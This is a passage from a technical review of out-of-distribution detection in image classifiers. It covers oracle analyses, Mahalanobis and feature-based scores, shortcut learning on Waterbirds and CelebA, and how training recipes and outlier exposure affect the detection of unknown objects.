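A detector can miss an unknown object because the network produces the same features for it as for a known one, or because the features differ but the score doesn't use the difference. Li and colleagues separated these causes with an *oracle*, a detector that has information no real detector would have. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the features of ImageNet photographs from those of unknown images, then tested it on other images from the same two collections.

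If even the oracle makes mistakes, Li and colleagues attribute them to *indistinguishable features*. To find the effect of *irrelevant features*, they started with the Mahalanobis score, which uses all the features. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best detection of the particular unknown set. The error of the Mahalanobis score then splits into three parts:

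$$1 - A_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{all}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

where each $A$ is an AUROC. With invented values of 0.75 for all features, 0.87 for the selected directions and 0.93 for the oracle, the total error of 0.25 consists of 0.07 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.06 from other causes.

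Irrelevant features can make unknown objects much harder to detect, even when each adds only a little noise. Suppose one feature differs between known and unknown objects by three standard deviations. A squared distance that uses only this feature has an AUROC of 0.97. If we add 500 independent features that have the same distribution for both groups, the average squared distance is 501 for known objects and 510 for unknown ones, with a standard deviation of about 32 between images. The AUROC falls to about 0.58.

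Selecting the directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.10 on average for two ResNets and two vision transformers. For the transformers, it removed nearly all of the error that wasn't due to indistinguishable features. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for Textures and iNaturalist. Engineers can't make this selection in practice because they don't know beforehand which unknown objects will turn up.

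The division is approximate. A linear oracle can only add up weighted features, so a more flexible one might find differences within the indistinguishable part, which Li and colleagues describe as irreducible. An oracle can also rely on differences in photographic style between two collections, which would make the features seem more informative about unknown classes than they are.

#### An earlier oracle with a different conclusion

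Garrepalli's oracle largely avoids the problem of style because the known and unknown classes came from the same dataset. The oracle was a random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees and is more flexible than a linear classifier. He compared three levels of performance for a ResNet-34, measured by AUROC.

| | CIFAR-10: 6 known, 4 unknown classes | CIFAR-100: 80 known, 20 unknown classes |
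|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, the best ordinary score | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle using the same features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle using features from a network trained on the unknown classes too | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary features held much more information about novelty than the maximum logit captured, and learning about the unknown classes improved the features further. On CIFAR-100, even the network trained on all 100 classes gave an AUROC of only 0.809. The CIFAR-100 networks labelled only about 56% of known images correctly, so this limit may be due more to weak networks than to a lack of information in the images.

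Garrepalli agrees with Li and colleagues that features contain information that the usual scores don't use. Garrepalli concluded that researchers should concentrate on better scores. Li and colleagues are more pessimistic because they believe a score can't pick out the useful features without examples of the unknown objects. GHOST is evidence against the strongest version of their view, since it raised the AUROC on NINCO from 0.83 to 0.91 using only statistics from the known classes. We don't know how much of the gap between the usual scores and an oracle it closed, because nobody has reported an oracle's performance for the same network and images.

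### Why does the Mahalanobis score succeed in some tests and fail in others?

The Mahalanobis score was by far the worst in Dietterich and Guyer's comparison, but Ming, Yin and Li found in 2022 that it did well at detecting images unrelated to the known classes. The obvious explanation is that Dietterich and Guyer's unknown classes were more similar to the known ones, since most came from the same dataset. An image that has little in common with the known classes should have features far from the average features of every known class.

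Dietterich and Guyer's results partly support this. The Mahalanobis score did better on the easier set of unknown ImageNet classes than on the harder one, but so did the maximum logit, which did far better than the Mahalanobis score on both. Unrelated images also tend to come from another source, so some of the Mahalanobis score's success on them may come from a difference in style.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* found that a distance-based score was usually the best detector on the closest unknown classes, where such scores should do worst if closeness were the whole explanation. On the paper's very difficult images, a version of the Mahalanobis score was the best of 21 detectors for six of the eight classifiers in the main comparison. The lead over the next best score was small, at 2.1 percentage points of FPR95 for ResNet-50 and 2.8 for DINOv3-7B, a much larger network. All six winners were also improved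 versions that first rescale every image's feature list to the same length. This helps because length varies between known classes, which can hide a difference in the pattern of features.

Lang and colleagues tested the effect of closeness most cleanly, because they kept the network and the score the same and changed only the unknown species. They measured the distance to the nearest training image after rescaling the features, rather than using the Mahalanobis score. This distance was the worst of their three scores both for species from a known genus and for plants and fungi. Without the rescaling, it did even worse on the closest species but better on the most distant ones, so the best way to measure distance seems to depend on how close the unknown classes are.

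Other experiments kept the same unknown images but changed the features or the formula. Garrepalli used the *local outlier factor*, which compares an image's distance from its neighbours with their distances from one another. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.443 for a network with ordinary training, which is worse than guessing. It was 0.660 for a network trained to place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. A distance score apparently works better when the network has been trained to make distances reflect class.

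Li and colleagues instead gradually replaced the Mahalanobis score's correction for the training images' spread with one that treats all directions alike. The changed score described ImageNet's features less accurately, but with a ResNet-50 it detected ImageNet-OOD images better at every step. For that network, the original correction was giving too much weight to directions that don't separate known objects from unknown ones.

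Closeness therefore explains some of the conflict between the Mahalanobis results, but the score can also fail or succeed on the same unknown images depending on how the network was trained and how the score weights the network's features. Dietterich and Guyer used small networks and the original formula, which probably made the score look worse than it would with a large pretrained network and rescaled features.

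### An imperfect alarm can be useful

Li and colleagues call the use of ordinary classifiers for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise". They have shown that confidence doesn't measure what engineers want to know, which is whether an image is OOD. Low confidence could still be a useful sign of unknown classes if the two usually occur together, just as smoke is a useful sign of fire.

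Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show unknown objects, and a detector has an FPR95 of 66.5%, the average Li and colleagues measured for MSP. It would flag 45 of the 900 known objects and about 34 of the unknown ones. About 34 of the 79 flagged images would therefore show unknown objects, compared with about eight of 79 images picked at random. A detector with GHOST's FPR95 of 26% on OpenImage-O would flag 74 of the unknown objects and also 45 known ones.

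The benefit shrinks when unknown objects are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 images show unknown objects, the weaker detector flags about 50 known objects and three unknown ones, and misses the other seven. This may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but not for an app that tells people which mushrooms are safe to eat, where a poisonous species missing from the training images may closely resemble an edible one. Lang and colleagues mention this case, and their results suggest that detection is weakest for such lookalikes.

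The objection in principle matters more when engineers try to predict how well an alarm will work. With the same network and score, GHOST accepted 26% of unknown objects from OpenImage-O and 47% of those from NINCO. An engineer who had tested only on OpenImage-O would have expected about half as many misses as NINCO produced. The engineer could not have predicted this gap from the known classes, because only the unknown objects differed. A benchmark result is therefore evidence about unknown objects like those in the benchmark, and that evidence weakens as the real unknown objects more closely resemble the known classes.

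How much false alarms matter also depends on what the low-confidence alarm is used for. If a person reviews every flagged image, false alarms from crowded scenes and mislabelled known objects do little harm, because many of those images deserve a second look anyway. But a biologist looking for new species in a million camera-trap pictures could struggle to find the few useful ones among the same false alarms.

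## How can one experiment separate shortcut use from failure to notice novelty?

A classifier that confidently labels a boat on a lake as a waterbird may be responding to the lake. It may also be responding to the boat, if the pointed bow activates a feature for bills. Training on more varied backgrounds might fix an error caused by the lake, but it would not fix one caused by the bow. An experiment has to change the object and its surroundings separately to tell these causes apart.

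### Two birds and two boats

A crossed design tests every combination of two properties of an image, which are whether it contains features of a known class and whether its setting was associated with that class in training. In the training set of the earlier classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, nearly every waterbird was on water. Kitchens and warehouses were associated with neither class.

In the simplest model, the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit equals a weight for the bird's features, if they are present, plus a weight for the water, if it is present. The table gives the confidence for three choices of weights. With two labels, confidence can't fall below 0.50. The last column describes an ideal system that rejects unknown objects.

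| Image | Relies on water (bird 0, water 4) | Relies on the bird (bird 4, water 0) | Relies on both (bird 2, water 2) | Detects unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | High |
| Duck in a kitchen | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.88 | High |
| Boat on a lake | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.88 | Low |
| Boat in a warehouse | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Low |

Comparing boats on lakes with the same boats in warehouses separates shortcut use from failure to notice novelty. If a classifier accepts 70% of the boats on lakes and 30% of them in warehouses, the lake can't explain the 30%. The classifier would fail to notice that those boats are novel even without a shortcut, and the lake adds the other 40 percentage points. Comparing the two duck images shows how much the shortcut hurts performance on known objects, which is what background-swap tests measure.

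The four images can't distinguish a classifier that relies on the bird from an ideal detector of unknown objects, because both give the boats low scores. The platypus from the earlier example would distinguish them, because the classifier would give it a confidence of 0.98 and the detector would give it a low score.

### Making the background more predictive

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) carries out part of this design. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, and varies the correlation between bird and background. At a correlation of 0.5, half the birds of each type have the matching background, so the background doesn't help predict the label. At 0.9, nine in ten birds have the matching background.

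They trained a ResNet-18 four times at each correlation, starting from pretrained weights, and scored images by energy. They explain the problem with a boat, but their test images were empty scenes of water and land. They compared these with unrelated images from a set of house numbers and two collections of other scenes. The table gives the FPR95.

| Correlation | Empty water and land scenes | Standard deviation over four runs | Unrelated images |
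|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 12.4 points | 19.2% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 13.1 points | 37.4% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 12.5 points | 51.3% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation severely worsens detection. For the empty scenes, these figures are weak evidence of that. The 14-point rise is hardly larger than the spread between runs, and nearly all of it comes between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. The AUROC supports the conclusion better. It falls from 0.885 to 0.810 and then to 0.798, with a spread of about 0.05 at the first two correlations.

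The row for 0.5 is more useful for separating the causes. The background didn't predict the label there, yet the classifier still accepted 60% of the empty scenes, about three times the share for unrelated images. Most of the failure therefore occurred even when the background offered no useful shortcut. An empty lake still shares most of its content with the training images, which may be enough to give it a score typical of familiar images.

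FPR95 rose by 32 points for the unrelated images, more than twice as much as for the empty scenes. This is puzzling, because a classifier that relies on water should give higher scores to lakes, not to house numbers. A lower threshold may explain the rise. When a classifier relies on the background, a waterbird on land has evidence for both classes and may get a low score. The threshold then has to fall to keep 95% of the birds, so more images of every kind pass it. If this happened, some of the rise for the empty scenes also came from the lower threshold rather than from higher scores for lakes.

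An experiment with handwritten digits by Ming and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They trained a network to tell 0 from 1 on coloured backgrounds, with two colours that tended to go with each digit. They then tested it on other digits against the same colours, which, like the boat on the lake, are unknown objects in familiar surroundings. As the share of training digits with a matching colour rose from 50% to 70% to 90%, the FPR95 for unknown digits rose from 5.4% to 13.5% to 30.5%. The spread was below 2 points for the first two figures and about 10 for the last. For unrelated images, the FPR95 stayed below 1% at the first two correlations and was 7.6% at the third. The shortcut therefore impaired detection mostly where the crossed design predicts, though a plain colour is a much simpler background than a photograph of a lake.

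### What the labels of empty scenes show

To check that the background was causing the errors, Ming and colleagues looked at the labels the classifier gave the empty scenes. It labeled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

If the background had no influence, a classifier that has to pick one of two labels would call the same share of both kinds of scene "waterbird", and the two percentages would add up to 100. They add up to 174.6, so the background clearly affects the label.

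The percentages from the label check show which class the background favours, but not how strongly. A classifier with a weight of 4 for the bird and only 0.1 for the water would label every empty lake "waterbird", because nothing else in the picture favours either class, but its confidence would be only 0.52. To prove that the background also causes the high scores, the experiment would have to compare the scores of empty lakes with those of scenes associated with neither bird.

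### Bald men and grey hair

Ming and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The classifier had to tell grey hair from other hair, and about 83% of the grey-haired people in its training set were men. The unknown images showed bald men, who share the gender of most grey-haired people in the training set but have no hair to classify. The FPR95 was 71.3% for bald men and 13.9% for unrelated images, and the classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair".

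This replicates the gap between familiar and unrelated images, but not the effect of the correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.7 reduced the FPR95 for bald men only from 71.3% to 70.2%, a difference well within the spread between runs. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. A bald man's photograph resembles the training images in nearly every respect, not just gender. Bald men tend to be older, and signs of age such as wrinkles predict grey hair, so the classifier could have given that label without using gender.

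### Distance scores mostly help with unrelated images

Besides energy, Ming and colleagues tried feature-based scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and a score that uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together. The table gives the FPR95 first for images with familiar surroundings, then for unrelated images. The correlation was 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA, and the digits used their strongest setting.

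| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7% / 47.5% | 83.7% / 22.6% | 43.0% / 3.2% |
| Energy | 74.2% / 37.4% | 71.3% / 13.9% | 30.5% / 7.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% / 0.8% | 78.8% / 2.3% | 15.0% / 0.04% |
| Gram matrices | 58.3% / 0.7% | 81.2% / 3.1% | 4.3% / 0.05% |

On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score almost eliminated errors on unrelated images, but for empty scenes it cut the FPR95 by only about 5 points. An unrelated image, such as a house number, has features far from those of any training image, while an empty lake shares many features with waterbird photographs. A researcher who tested only on unrelated images would have concluded that the score had solved the problem.

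Both feature-based scores did much better on the coloured digits, perhaps because those pictures contain only a digit and a plain colour. On CelebA, neither beat energy for bald men.

### Why comparing environments may not remove the shortcut

One way to discourage shortcuts is to train in several environments, such as different regions or cameras, and keep only features that predict the label the same way in all of them. Ming and colleagues prove in five steps that this can fail.

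1. An image has bird features and background features. Both follow bell curves whose centres depend on the class. The curves for the bird features are the same in every environment, but those for the background differ.
2. The learner keeps only features whose best weight is the same in every environment.
3. Suppose there are no more environments than background features, and no environment's average background is a weighted sum of the others'. There is then always some combination of background features, $s$, whose best weight is the same in every environment, so the learner may keep it.
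4. An image without a bird can have other features that favour neither class. The classifier's answer then depends only on $s$. If the two classes are equally common,

$$P(\text{waterbird}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta s}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that depends on how well the background separates the classes.

5. Any confidence $c$ below 1 is therefore possible, at $s = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c}{1-c}$.

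Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and $s$ has a mean and standard deviation of 1 in waterbird photographs. An empty scene with an $s$ of 1 gets a confidence of 0.88. Confidence reaches 0.99 when $s$ is 2.3, a level that about one in ten waterbird photographs reach. In this example, an empty scene doesn't have to be bizarre to get high confidence.

Steps 4 and 5 apply to any such classifier that gives the background some weight, and they resemble the earlier case of an airplane with more evidence for "cat" than any cat. The theorem also shows that checking for consistency between environments can leave that weight in place. The proof shows that a classifier using only the background can make fewer errors than one using only the bird, if the background is the stronger signal. But the theorem assumes bell curves and a linear classifier, and it doesn't establish how common such images are.

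Ming and colleagues also tested five training methods meant to make a classifier depend less on its environment. The best method lowered the FPR95 for empty Waterbirds scenes from 74.2% to 70.8%, and for bald men from 71.3% to 68.8%. Both improvements are smaller than the spread between runs.

### The same test with frozen networks

The networks used in 2021 were small, and training on the shortcut data changed all their weights. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) instead used pretrained networks and left their features unchanged. It compared 11 existing scores with a new one, SPROD, on five tests.

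- **Waterbirds**, with a correlation of 0.9 and empty scenes as the unknown images.
- **CelebA**, with blond hair instead of grey, and bald men as the unknown images.
- **UrbanCars**, where city and country cars each usually appear with a matching background and a matching second object. The unknown images have the background and the object but no car.
- **Animals MetaCoCo**, with 26 kinds of animals in settings such as snow, grass and water. Each round leaves two kinds out of training and uses them as unknowns.
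- **Spurious ImageNet**, photographs of things that accompany a class but don't include it, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

The table gives the FPR95 for ResNet-50, again with familiar surroundings first and unrelated images second. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's features to those of the closest training images.

| Test | MSP | Nearest neighbour | SPROD |
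|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.9% / 76.5% | 4.8% / 0.0% | 4.7% / 0.0% |
| CelebA | 98.7% / 85.2% | 94.4% / 0.0% | 93.7% / 0.0% |
| UrbanCars | 97.3% / 95.6% | 42.5% / 0.0% | 19.0% / 0.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 83.8% / 46.1% | 79.9% / 0.0% | 70.1% / 0.0% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 74.1% / 34.8% | 70.4% / 0.6% | 58.0% / 0.0% |

In the three tests with only two classes, ordinary confidence failed to reject unrelated images nearly as often as images of familiar surroundings. On Waterbirds, it accepted 88% of the empty scenes and 77% of the unrelated images, so familiar scenery accounts for at most about 11 points of the 88%. The main problem there was a failure to notice novelty of any kind. In the two tests with many classes, the difference between the two acceptance rates was about 40 points.

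We can't attribute that difference entirely to the setting. A cat on grass shares fur and legs with a known dog on grass, as well as the background, while a house number shares none of these. Unlike the empty scenes of Waterbirds, Animals MetaCoCo contains real unknown objects in familiar places. But separating the effect of the setting from that of the animal's appearance would also require photographs of the same unknown animals in places unlike any in the training set.

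The nearest-neighbour results on Waterbirds weaken the pessimistic conclusion from 2021. They show that a pretrained network's features can help detect when a familiar scene has no bird in it, even when the classifier's confidence doesn't. Zohrabi and colleagues also found that training the whole network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, particularly for scores based on features. Training on a task with only two labels may discard features that would show the bird is missing.

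This success didn't extend to every shortcut. Even the best score accepted more than 93% of the bald men, although Zohrabi and colleagues caution that CelebA has many labelling errors. On the unknown animals, the nearest-neighbour score had the same AUROC as ordinary confidence, 0.797. On Spurious ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score was far worse than confidence, with an AUROC of 0.584 against 0.831. Good features seem to make it easy to detect that an empty lake has no bird, but an unknown animal shares many features with a known one.

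#### Splitting each class by its surroundings

SPROD measures an image's distance to an average, as several older scores do, but it is designed to give each class a separate average for each kind of surroundings. The surroundings aren't labeled, so SPROD infers them from classification mistakes. It first assigns every training image to the class with the nearest average. Waterbirds assigned to the landbird class probably have land behind them, so they form their own group. SPROD then moves each image to the nearest group within its true class and recalculates the averages.

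An example with two features shows why this helps. The bird feature is 0.5 for waterbirds and −0.5 for landbirds, and the background feature is 1 for water and −1 for land. If nine in ten birds have the matching background, the waterbird average is (0.5, 0.8) and the landbird average is (−0.5, −0.8). An empty lake at (0, 1) is 0.54 from the nearest average, but a waterbird on land at (0.5, −1) is 1.02 from it, so the empty lake looks more familiar than a real waterbird. With a separate average for each combination of bird and background, the distances are 0.5 for the empty lake and 0 for the waterbird on land, so the waterbird correctly looks more familiar.

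SPROD had the lowest FPR95 on four of the five tests, and its lead was largest on UrbanCars. Its lead on Animals MetaCoCo is harder to judge because the paper gives the spread between runs as 12 points in its main results and 1.2 in its appendix.

#### Stronger pretrained networks

Averaged over the five tests, the FPR95 of ordinary confidence fell from 88.4% with ResNet-50 to 81.1% with DINOv2 and 67.8% with ConvNeXt. For SPROD, it fell from 49.1% to 43.0% and 35.2%, respectively. Better features help, but they barely reduce some failures. With DINOv2, SPROD still accepted 94.7% of the bald men.

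One way to avoid learning the shortcut is to use CLIP, which is trained on captions. MCM uses CLIP to compare an image with the names of the classes, and needs no training on Waterbirds. Zohrabi and colleagues collected three published figures for its FPR95 on the empty scenes: 5.9% in the original paper, and 14.5% and 25.7% in two later papers that retested it. Given this spread, small differences between published results on this test mean little. A low FPR95 here also doesn't show that CLIP resists shortcuts, because it wasn't trained on the correlation between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds.

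### Training a network to respond less to the background

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, changed the network instead of the score. Before a convolutional network produces its final features, it has a separate list of features for each region of the image, which it then averages. Their method trains a classifier in the usual way and then applies its classification layer to each region separately. If a region gives the image's true class a probability below a small threshold $\delta$, the method treats it as background. Further training then minimises

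$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{z \in S} \max(\|z\| - \mu,\, 0)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $S$ is the set of background regions, $\|z\|$ is the length of a region's feature list, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\mu$ is 3, a background region with a length of 5 adds a penalty of 2, and one with a length of 2 adds nothing. The network therefore learns to respond weakly to these regions, which is meant to make it respond weakly to unknown images with similar scenery too.

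With ResNet-50 and 100 ImageNet classes, this lowered the average FPR95 of ordinary confidence from 68.3% to 41.6%. Results on individual test sets only partly support the explanation. With ReAct, a score that caps unusually large features before calculating energy, the FPR95 fell from 47.6% to 25.9% on one collection of scenes and from 47.2% to 36.8% on another. It also fell from 50.9% to 30.0% on close-up photographs of textures, which share little scenery with ImageNet. On nature photographs from iNaturalist, it rose from 30.6% to 34.6%.

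Ye and colleagues didn't test the method on Waterbirds or any other dataset with a controlled shortcut, and its rule for choosing background regions may miss the regions that matter there. If water strongly predicts "waterbird", the classifier gives the true class a high probability for a region of water, so the method doesn't penalise it. With only two labels, even a region that favours neither class gets a probability of about 0.5 for the true one, far above the paper's thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01.

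*BackMix* (Zohrabi et al., 2025) breaks the link between object and background more directly, by replacing patches of background with patches from other images and keeping the label, so that water also appears behind landbirds. Its published FPR95 on Waterbirds is still 81.7%, though with a different network from the one Ming's group used. The method finds the object with a map of the regions that contribute most to the classifier's answer. If the classifier already relies on water, the map could include the lake as part of the bird, and the method would leave the shortcut in place.

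## Do better classifiers, more data or special training improve the recognition of novelty?

A classifier that is better at labelling its known classes might also be better at noticing objects that belong to none of them. Vaze and colleagues argued for this in 2022 after comparing networks of various designs. Networks with higher closed-set accuracy, meaning accuracy on known classes, also tended to be better at detecting unknown classes. Galil and colleagues later reported the same for ordinary confidence (MSP) across many pretrained networks. If accuracy itself caused the improvement, engineers could get better detection simply by training better classifiers.

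Networks of different designs differ in more than accuracy, though. A larger network may compute more features, which could help it both label known objects and detect unknown ones. An experiment to isolate the effect of accuracy has to change the training while keeping the design and the training images the same.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet and most differing only in their training method. They adapted the collection from Gavrikov and Keuper's study of shape bias. Some networks had adversarial training, some learned from heavily altered images, and some used recent training recipes designed for high accuracy. They combined each network with 21 detection scores and tested it on eight sets of unknown images, ranging from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and artificial test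 patterns.

Detection of novel images improved with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, which labels 76.19% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 up to that level and −0.082 above it, where detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose. Across all networks, the correlation was 0.04.

A correlation of −0.082 is very weak. The ranking by accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking by detection (the correlation squared is 0.007). The paper reports the correlation as highly significant, but it would not be with only 56 data points, so the calculation must have used the many separate results for each network. With enough results, even a tiny correlation can be significant.

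The results for individual networks are more revealing. The table gives the average AUROC over all 21 scores and eight test sets.

| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with a strong attack | 56.2% | 0.74 |
| On repainted images (Stylized-ImageNet) | 60.2% | 0.85 |
| Adversarial, with the attack strength set to zero | 75.9% | 0.89 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.90 |
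| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.80 |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 0.87 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.74 |

An attack strength of zero is ordinary training. AugMix mixes several distorted copies of one image. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and trains the network to divide its probability between the two labels. The last two rows show recipes that combine several techniques.

The most accurate network, TorchVision 2, detected unknown images no better on average than an adversarially trained network that got nearly half its labels wrong, but AugMix improved accuracy without harming detection. Whether detection declines as accuracy increases therefore depends on how engineers improve accuracy. The rise in detection with accuracy is also less general than the correlation suggests, because most of the networks with low accuracy had adversarial training. The network trained on repainted images was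 about as inaccurate as the one trained with a strong attack, but its AUROC was much higher.

Krumpl and colleagues found that CutMix, TorchVision 2 and a similar method called MixUp compress the features and narrow the range of the maximum logit, so familiar and unknown images overlap more. The training labels are a likely reason. When a label gives one class a probability of 1, the network can always lower its loss by increasing that class's lead. If the label gives 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, the loss is lowest when the cat logit leads the dog logit by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and any larger lead raises the loss. Very typical cats can then no longer get the very high scores that would set them apart from unknown objects.

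The calibration figures fit this explanation. TorchVision 2 had an ECE of 41%. It labelled 81% of the images correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 19 points of that error, and underconfidence must account for the rest.

### Some detectors depend on the training recipe

Krumpl and colleagues found large differences among the 21 scores behind this average. In networks more accurate than the original, detection fell sharply for SCALE, which rescales the features, and for ReAct, which caps unusually large ones, but hardly changed for GRAM, which is based on how features occur together. The researchers retuned the scores' settings for each network, using some unknown images, so outdated settings are unlikely to explain the failures.

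They also divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The type of unknown image accounted for 34%. The particular pairing of network and score accounted for 21%, more than the network alone (10%) or the score alone (7%). A score that works well with the original ResNet-50 may therefore be a poor choice for a network trained differently. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but it could still perform poorly on a network trained with one of the newer recipes.

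In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to predict which scores for detecting novel images work well with a given network. They compared 22 scores on small convolutional networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned versions of pretrained vision transformers. The training images came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet. They trained the convolutional networks with three methods, one of which gave the network a fixed reward for declining to answer.

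No score was best in every case. On the convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best when the unknown images resembled the training images, and scores based on the geometry of the features did better as the images became more different. This broad pattern held for all three training methods, although the best individual scores changed. On the transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly a few main directions of variation could reconstruct an image's features.

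The researchers then looked for a property of the network that would predict these rankings. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class's training images often cluster closely around the class average, and the averages line up with the classification weights. This is called *neural collapse*. Networks with similar degrees of collapse tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70.

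This is useful because an engineer can measure collapse from training images alone. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a simple model that used eight such measurements to recommend a shortlist of scores. They fitted it on one convolutional design, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. The table shows how far, on average, the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22, using the paper's own measure of detection error.

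| How different the unknown images are | Best single score for every network | Random shortlist of the same size | Recommended shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The recommended shortlist cut the shortfall of the best single score by 55% to 80%. But the list contained about eight scores, and the test counted only the best of them, which an engineer would still have to identify. A random list of the same length achieved much of this improvement. On 47 ImageNet networks, random lists did about as well as recommended ones. The method therefore seems useful only when moving between closely related convolutional networks.

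### Do detectors just find likely mistakes?

A classifier is usually less confident in its wrong labels than in its correct ones. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes on known objects, so fewer known objects get low scores and look unknown. This could improve the measured detection of unknown objects even if their scores stay the same.

To test this, Krumpl and colleagues compared unknown images with the known images that the network had labelled correctly and, separately, with those it had mislabelled. The table gives AUROCs for three scores, summarised over all 56 networks.

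| Score | Correctly labelled against unknown | Mislabelled against unknown | Correctly labelled against mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM uses layers throughout the network, not just the last one. In each layer, it measures how strongly each pair of patterns occurs together, then checks whether the values fall outside the range found in training images of the predicted class. A blurry photo of a dog that could be either of two breeds may still have ordinary combinations of patterns, so GRAM can classify it as familiar while MSP gives it a low score.

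MSP is much worse at telling mislabelled known objects from unknown ones. We can work out how much this makes its overall AUROC depend on accuracy. If the classifier labels a share $a$ of the known images correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{mislabelled}}$$

Using the figures for MSP, an accuracy of 60% gives an overall AUROC of 0.815, and an accuracy of 80% gives 0.861. AUROC improves entirely because the classifier mislabels fewer of the images in the comparison. For GRAM, the same change in accuracy has no effect. Studies that used MSP were therefore likely to find some connection between accuracy and detection.

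This can't be the whole explanation, because Krumpl and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they looked at correctly labelled and mislabelled images separately. The average gap between the two groups across all 21 scores was about 0.10, but there was almost no gap for the networks trained with MixUp and CutMix.

GRAM did no better than chance at telling correct labels from wrong ones (AUROC 0.500), so an engineer who also wants to catch mislabelled known objects would need a second score. MSP is a reasonable candidate, since Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that probability-based scores were the best at this task.

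The figures for all three scores also include results on images of digits, clothing and artificial patterns, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so they don't show that GRAM would do as well on a new species from a known genus.

### Training on examples of the unknown

Ordinary training never asks a classifier to be unsure about anything. *Outlier exposure* adds a second set of images, showing objects from none of the known classes, and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels for them. Hein and colleagues did something similar with noise, but outlier exposure uses real photographs. The training loss is

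$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{known}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{outliers}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{known}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count, and, for $K$ classes,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outliers}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k \quad \text{averaged over the outlier images}$$

Suppose a classifier has ten classes. If it gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, the outlier loss is 4.15. If it gives every class 0.1, the loss is 2.30, the lowest possible value.

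Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs from 597 other classes as the outliers. Detection improved for most sets of unknown images, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on changed images of known classes, including distorted CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs from other sources. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

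A likely reason is that the classifier learned to give low confidence to anything that doesn't look like a CIFAR-10 picture, even if it shows a known object. The choice of outliers may have made this worse. They were shrunken ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to treat the ImageNet style as a sign of an unknown object, and two of the test sets contain ImageNet photographs of CIFAR-10's classes. The ImageNet style can't explain the loss of accuracy on the distorted CIFAR-10 pictures. Li and colleagues used one small network, one set of outliers and one value of $\alpha$, so the size of the loss could be quite different in other setups.

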